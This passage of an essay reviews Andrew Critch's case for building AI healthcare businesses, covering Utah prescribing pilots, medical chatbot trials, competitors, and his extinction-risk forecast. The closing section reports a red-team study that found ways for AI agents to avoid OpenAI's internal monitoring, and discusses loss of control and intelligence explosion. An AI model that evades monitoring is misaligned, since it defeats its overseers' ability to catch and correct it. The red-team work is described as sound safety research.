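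Three months later, Utah let an AI issue new prescriptions as well. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes an acne treatment service from Nolla Health, with prices starting at $4.99 a month. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

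That same week, Bruce (2026) covered four pilots, including Doctronic's, in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* and reported that two established health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. The program had grown despite the medical board's objection.

The Utah companies fit Critch's description of a human industry because they serve patients and can't grow without them. A cheap acne treatment may help people who would otherwise go without. But the companies benefit when the state relaxes a rule that requires a doctor, so Critch's approach of strengthening businesses that serve people conflicts here with his approach of requiring human involvement. He expects successful businesses to campaign for rules that require it, but the support in California and Illinois came from professional associations, whose members had work to protect.

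Professionals can therefore win protection in some places and lose it in others, even while patients still need them for most care. All three disputes were about who should provide care or decide who gets it. None was between healthcare and the machine economy over land or electricity, and all took place while hospitals needed human staff. Doctors today can threaten to withhold work that no machine can yet do, but after AGI they would have to win without that threat, against companies that might be many times richer than the health industry.

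## Why healthcare, and why not an AI lab or a government

Critch would like people to found businesses in any industry that serves humans, but healthcare is his favorite. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he gives five reasons. Healthcare adds years of healthy life, and it is a good place to work out how AI should look after people. It seldom alarms rival states. The idea of health applies to societies as well as bodies, and he thinks his own company can contribute. He doesn't need all five reasons to prove right.

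### Years of healthy life

Health economists measure the benefit of care in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as one QALY and a year in poorer health counts as less, so a treatment that gives someone four more years at half of full health adds two QALYs. Critch argues that good healthcare adds QALYs for humans, and perhaps for other species.

Few people would dispute this about healthcare in general, but AI doesn't always add to it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomly chose about half of 103 clinical officers, who treat patients without being doctors, to get help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the result favored the AI,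 but chance could explain the difference. The help was safe, and any benefit was probably modest. Two weeks is too short to detect some benefits, such as an earlier cancer diagnosis, and Critch's company mainly helps patients rather than clinicians.

The quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) that healthcare provides are also a reason to work in it, whether or not humanity is in danger. People in EA often compare charities by their cost per QALY, and Critch's company would then compete with malaria nets and vaccines. He doesn't estimate that cost for his company.

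### How AI should look after people

A good doctor wants patients to get well but lets them refuse treatment, and explains enough for them to choose. Critch thinks AI has to learn the same balance between caring for people and respecting their autonomy and informed consent. He considers this balance central to deciding what it means for AI to be aligned with humanity, that is, to act in humanity's interests. Healthcare lets developers work on the problem with real products.

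A large British experiment shows how hard even explaining can be. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults medical scenarios to act out at home. Three doctors had written ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, from staying home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the possible conditions for each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

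When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the chatbots, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response and worse at naming conditions.

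Much of the knowledge was lost in the conversations between participants and chatbots. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant left important information out of the first message. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but participants often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. When two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, chatbots correctly sent one to emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

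Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with AI systems playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their scores hardly predicted where real people would struggle. This is good evidence for Critch's view that developers need to work with real people, because a company that tested its product only on exam questions and simulated patients would have missed the problem.

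The participants weren't ill, and the models date from 2024. ChatGPT now asks follow-up questions about six times as often as it used to, according to OpenAI figures in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). But one of the researchers writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies with newer models suggest the same problems remain. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites one such study, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which ChatGPT Health recommended care within 24 to 48 hours for more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department.

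Preparing someone for an appointment is easier, and it is close to what Critch's company sells. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, tested this with 802 American adults who wanted to prepare for a real visit. All of them used the same Google model, either as an ordinary chatbot with minimal instructions or with a set routine in which it asked about their situation, explained what to expect and helped them list questions for the doctor.

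Afterward, 73.8% of those who had the routine felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those with the ordinary chatbot. Clinicians who didn't know the study's design also judged the routine's preparation more complete. So better use of the same model can fix part of what went wrong in the British experiment. But the study had no group without AI, and all the researchers worked for Google. Only 59 people reported on a later visit, too few to tell whether the routine had helped, and nobody measured their health.

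Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. This matters for Critch because he wants businesses that grow by helping people. Customers reward a service that makes them feel helped, so a company could grow while giving mediocre medical advice. It could also give excellent advice that leaves patients no better prepared. Both are alignment problems that a company couldn't detect from sales figures alone.

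In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot at two hospitals in western China. They randomly assigned 2,069 people to see a specialist with or without first talking to the chatbot, which wrote a report for the doctor. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used the chatbot on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it. Patients who used it on their own also found communication easier and rated their doctors as more attentive. Knowing they had used the chatbot may have influenced their ratings, but it couldn't have affected the measured times as much.

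None of these studies tested informed consent, but the effect of drug ads on chatbots shows why someone should. Shryock (2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*) reports on a test of 12 AI models with 33 cases written by physicians. A clearly labeled drug advertisement raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. A patient who follows such advice may believe it reflects only their own needs.

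Healthcare is therefore a good place to study how AI should help a person who can question it, ignore it or get a second opinion. Researchers can learn much less there about AI that resists correction, or about an economy that nobody can control. Other developers can benefit only if a company publishes what it learns.

### Rivals and civilizations

As in 2022, Critch expects China and the United States to worry less about each other's progress in healthcare than in education, and he now adds entertainment as another possible source of propaganda. The chatbot in the Chinese trial ran on a model from OpenAI, an American company, which fits his view. Either country's military seems unlikely to accept a similar arrangement. But AI that helps design medicines may also help design pathogens, and a treatment that greatly extended life in only one country could cause resentment. Critch claims only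 that healthcare is less destabilizing than most uses of AI, which is plausible. This makes healthcare a fairly safe industry to build up, but it doesn't show that doing so would ease a race in other kinds of AI.

Critch's most ambitious reason is theoretical and develops his 2022 interest in health at many scales. He thinks all healthy things, from cells to perhaps civilizations, sustain themselves, live in harmony with others, and keep boundaries that are flexible but still work. He hopes neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules, will help turn these ideas into precise definitions. He uses immunology as a model for how humanity could stay secure without central control, since immune cells respond to threats locally. He credits Barack Obama with expressing a similar idea in a 2016 *Wired* interview.

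The comparison is limited. The cells in a body share nearly all their genes and depend on the same body to survive, and the immune system kills cells that threaten the body. Citizens and countries have conflicting interests, and people disagree about which of them are threats. People would have to settle these disagreements before a precise definition could guide anyone.

One reader pointed out that healthcare "in this general sense is highly relevant to machines". This is a serious problem for Critch, who chose healthcare because it serves humans and not machines. A network of automated factories also has to sustain itself, repair damage and keep intruders out, so the machine economy could use a theory of health that applied at every scale, if Critch found one. The objection doesn't apply to ordinary medicine, such as asthma drugs, because machines don't need it. But this means that healthcare's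 value as a human industry comes from treating bodies, and the general theory adds nothing to that value.

### One more patient service

Critch's last reason is that his company can contribute to patient advocacy and diagnosis at scale. He mentions that his cofounders have thought about AI's effects on humanity for well over a decade. That may help them choose worthwhile goals, but it doesn't show that they can win customers.

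They have a lot of competition. Axios (2025) reported that by August 2025, several start-ups were offering to build AI patient advocates from people's medical records, and venture capitalists were investing millions in them. Citizen Health's *Your AI Advocate Is Now With You in Every Moment That Matters* describes plans for an advocate that schedules appointments and handles insurance appeals.

Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions in Utah, already does much of what Critch described. The app collects a user's records in one place and answers questions about them, according to the developer's description in *Doctronic*, an entry on the website of Medicare, the US government's health insurance program mainly for older people. If the health information networks don't return the records, Doctronic asks the provider for them. The basic service is free, and users can also see one of the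 company's own physicians. Doctronic claims more than 10 million patients.

OpenAI is much larger still. Its feature that connects ChatGPT to users' medical records is widely available in the US. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January, according to OpenAI figures in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

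In 2024 a small company could still hope to show others that such a service was possible. That demonstration is no longer needed, so HealthcareAgents has to do something better than its competitors. Patients hire it directly, so it has less reason to favor a particular drug than a service funded by advertising does. It might also lobby for humanity while others lobby only for themselves. OpenAI has a weaker interest in the human economy than a hospital does, because it can sell its models to mines and factories as well as to patients.

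The competition is better news for Critch's wider hopes, since he wants human industries to adopt AI quickly and his argument doesn't depend on which company does it. But it means his own company's success or failure will probably make little difference to the result.

He also hopes to make progress on life extension research, starting sometime between 2027 and 2030. This could support his argument, though he doesn't say so, because one of the routes to successionism he describes begins with selfish people who reason that they will die anyway. Someone who expects to live for centuries has more to lose if humanity ends. But Critch describes no research program, and a company that prepares patients for appointments would need very different staff and much more money to run one.

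### Mental health instead

A reader who works on mental health asked why Critch hadn't chosen that field, since it seemed to meet all the same criteria. The reader expected progress there to be easier and to show results sooner, and suspected that many social conflicts, including those about AI, could dissolve if the people involved resolved conflicts over their own egos. In the reader's view, emotionally secure leaders would cooperate more easily, whereas better physical health would do much less for coordination.

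This gives mental health a more direct connection to extinction than Critch offers for physical health, because failure to coordinate drives his production web. But the connection depends on treating the few hundred people who make the biggest decisions about AI, and a service for the general public might never reach them. Even calm executives can still face investors who want them to move faster. Critch and Hay had also rated therapy below healthcare in 2022, partly because it offered no way to test physical assistance.

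Researchers have tested conversational agents for therapy in a growing number of randomized trials, as *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* notes, but tests of leading models in psychiatry have found substantial gaps in consistency and safety, particularly in conversations with several turns. Critch doesn't have to choose between mental and physical health, though. Another reader, who had skimmed his business proposal, thought the service would work for both.

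### Why he doesn't work full-time on control

Critch expects readers to ask why he doesn't work full-time with AI labs or governments, since he takes loss of control seriously and thinks it would come sooner. He answers that people who ask this are ignoring most of the human economy, which he considers a warning sign. This is a fair complaint about EA's habits. But labs build the systems that people might lose control of, and governments can regulate them, so anyone worried about loss of control has good reason to start with labs and governments.

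Critch still spends 1 to 1.5 days of a five-day workweek (20% to 30%) on the control problem. He writes, advocates and supports philanthropy through his work for UC Berkeley and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Loss of control accounts for about 41% of the extinction risk in his forecast, but the share of time he spends on it doesn't need to match, because what matters is how much each extra day achieves.

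Critch's third answer is that he thinks he has been relatively good at anticipating technology and its problems over the past ten years, so he should keep looking about five years ahead. One problem he foresees is the elimination of the healthcare industry in the 2030s. He doesn't list his past predictions in the post, so readers can't check his record there. Being good at seeing dangers early also doesn't necessarily make someone the right person to build a company to address them.

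The other two answers are about what Critch values. He would find it rewarding to help people with their health even if humanity didn't survive, and caring about the work gives his team something positive to focus on. He also wants more ambitious young people with good motives to build businesses, because industry drives so much of the world. These are good reasons for him to enjoy his job and keep at it, but they are of little use to a reader who doesn't share his taste for business.

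### What his forecast implies

Critch's figures allow a simple calculation that he doesn't make in the post. Let L be the chance of extinction through loss of control. Let D be the chance of extinction through industrial dehumanization, given that humanity gets past the first danger. Humanity has to survive both, so:

Survival = (1 − L)(1 − D)

With L at 35% and D at 77%, the figure that follows from his forecast, survival comes to about 15%. Taking one percentage point off each risk in turn gives:

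| | L | D | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch's forecast | 35% | 77% | 14.95% |
| One point less loss of control | 34% | 77% | 15.18% |
| One point less industrial dehumanization | 35% | 76% | 15.60% |

By Critch's numbers, reducing the slow risk, D, raises the chance of survival about 2.8 times as much per percentage point as reducing L. Lowering D by one point adds 0.65 points, because it helps in the 65% of futures where people keep control. Lowering L by one point adds only 0.23 points, because people die later anyway in most of the futures where it prevents a loss of control.

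This supports his choice only for people who share his pessimism about D. For someone who puts L at 35% and D at 10%, the ranking reverses, because cutting L is worth 0.9 points and cutting D is worth 0.65. Cutting L is worth more whenever D is lower than L, and the two cuts are worth the same when L and D are equal.

The calculation also assumes that the two risks are equally hard to reduce by a point. If a year of work could take three points off L or one point off D, working on L would be slightly better even with Critch's figures. Nobody knows the real ratio. A founder of one patient service among many might reduce D by a tiny fraction of a point, while a researcher who finds a flaw in how a leading lab monitors its systems might reduce L by much more.

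Timing also matters, because most of the loss-of-control risk in Critch's forecast falls before 2030, and loss of control can't be prevented after it happens. Some work on human industries can wait until the 2030s, although he wants those industries to secure their gains from AI before then.

### Automated AI research in 2026

In 2024, Critch thought loss of control was "much more imminent but also much less neglected" than when he began. He wanted governments to allow many uses of AI but strictly prohibit fully automated AI research, because systems that improve their successors without human involvement could cause an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid growth in AI's abilities.

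Critch's readers disagreed about whether anyone would try to cause an intelligence explosion. One thought it would be relatively easy to prevent, since people would probably be scared enough. Another replied that the leaders of all the major AI companies were excited about an intelligence explosion and "gunning for" it. A third doubted this, because the labs seemed to have put little effort into automating their own research.

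The labs are now trying to automate AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. People still do important parts of the work. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that two models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one.

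The ban Critch wants would cover only full automation, so an automated researcher that takes instructions from people might be legal. This makes the ban hard to write, because companies can automate one task after another, and lawmakers would have to decide how much human involvement is enough.

Enforcement could be harder still. One reader argued that within ten years, better algorithms and hardware would let people do this kind of research on home computers, so governments would end up confiscating those computers. Another replied that even a one-year pause would substantially improve humanity's chances. A reader who favored preparing for a pause guessed that companies and countries would need about three years to get ready. If they started in December 2026, they would finish more than a year and a half after OpenAI's target date.

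More people work on loss of control than in 2012, but there is still useful work to do. Two researchers, from the evaluation group METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, according to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). They also found that when the testing began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

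If two people can find gaps like these in three weeks, another capable person could still add a lot, and Critch's claim that the problem is no longer neglected looks weaker than it did in 2024. His preferred safeguard also needs people to draft a law and persuade governments to pass it. When he wrote the post, he had at most a day and a half a week for all his work on control.
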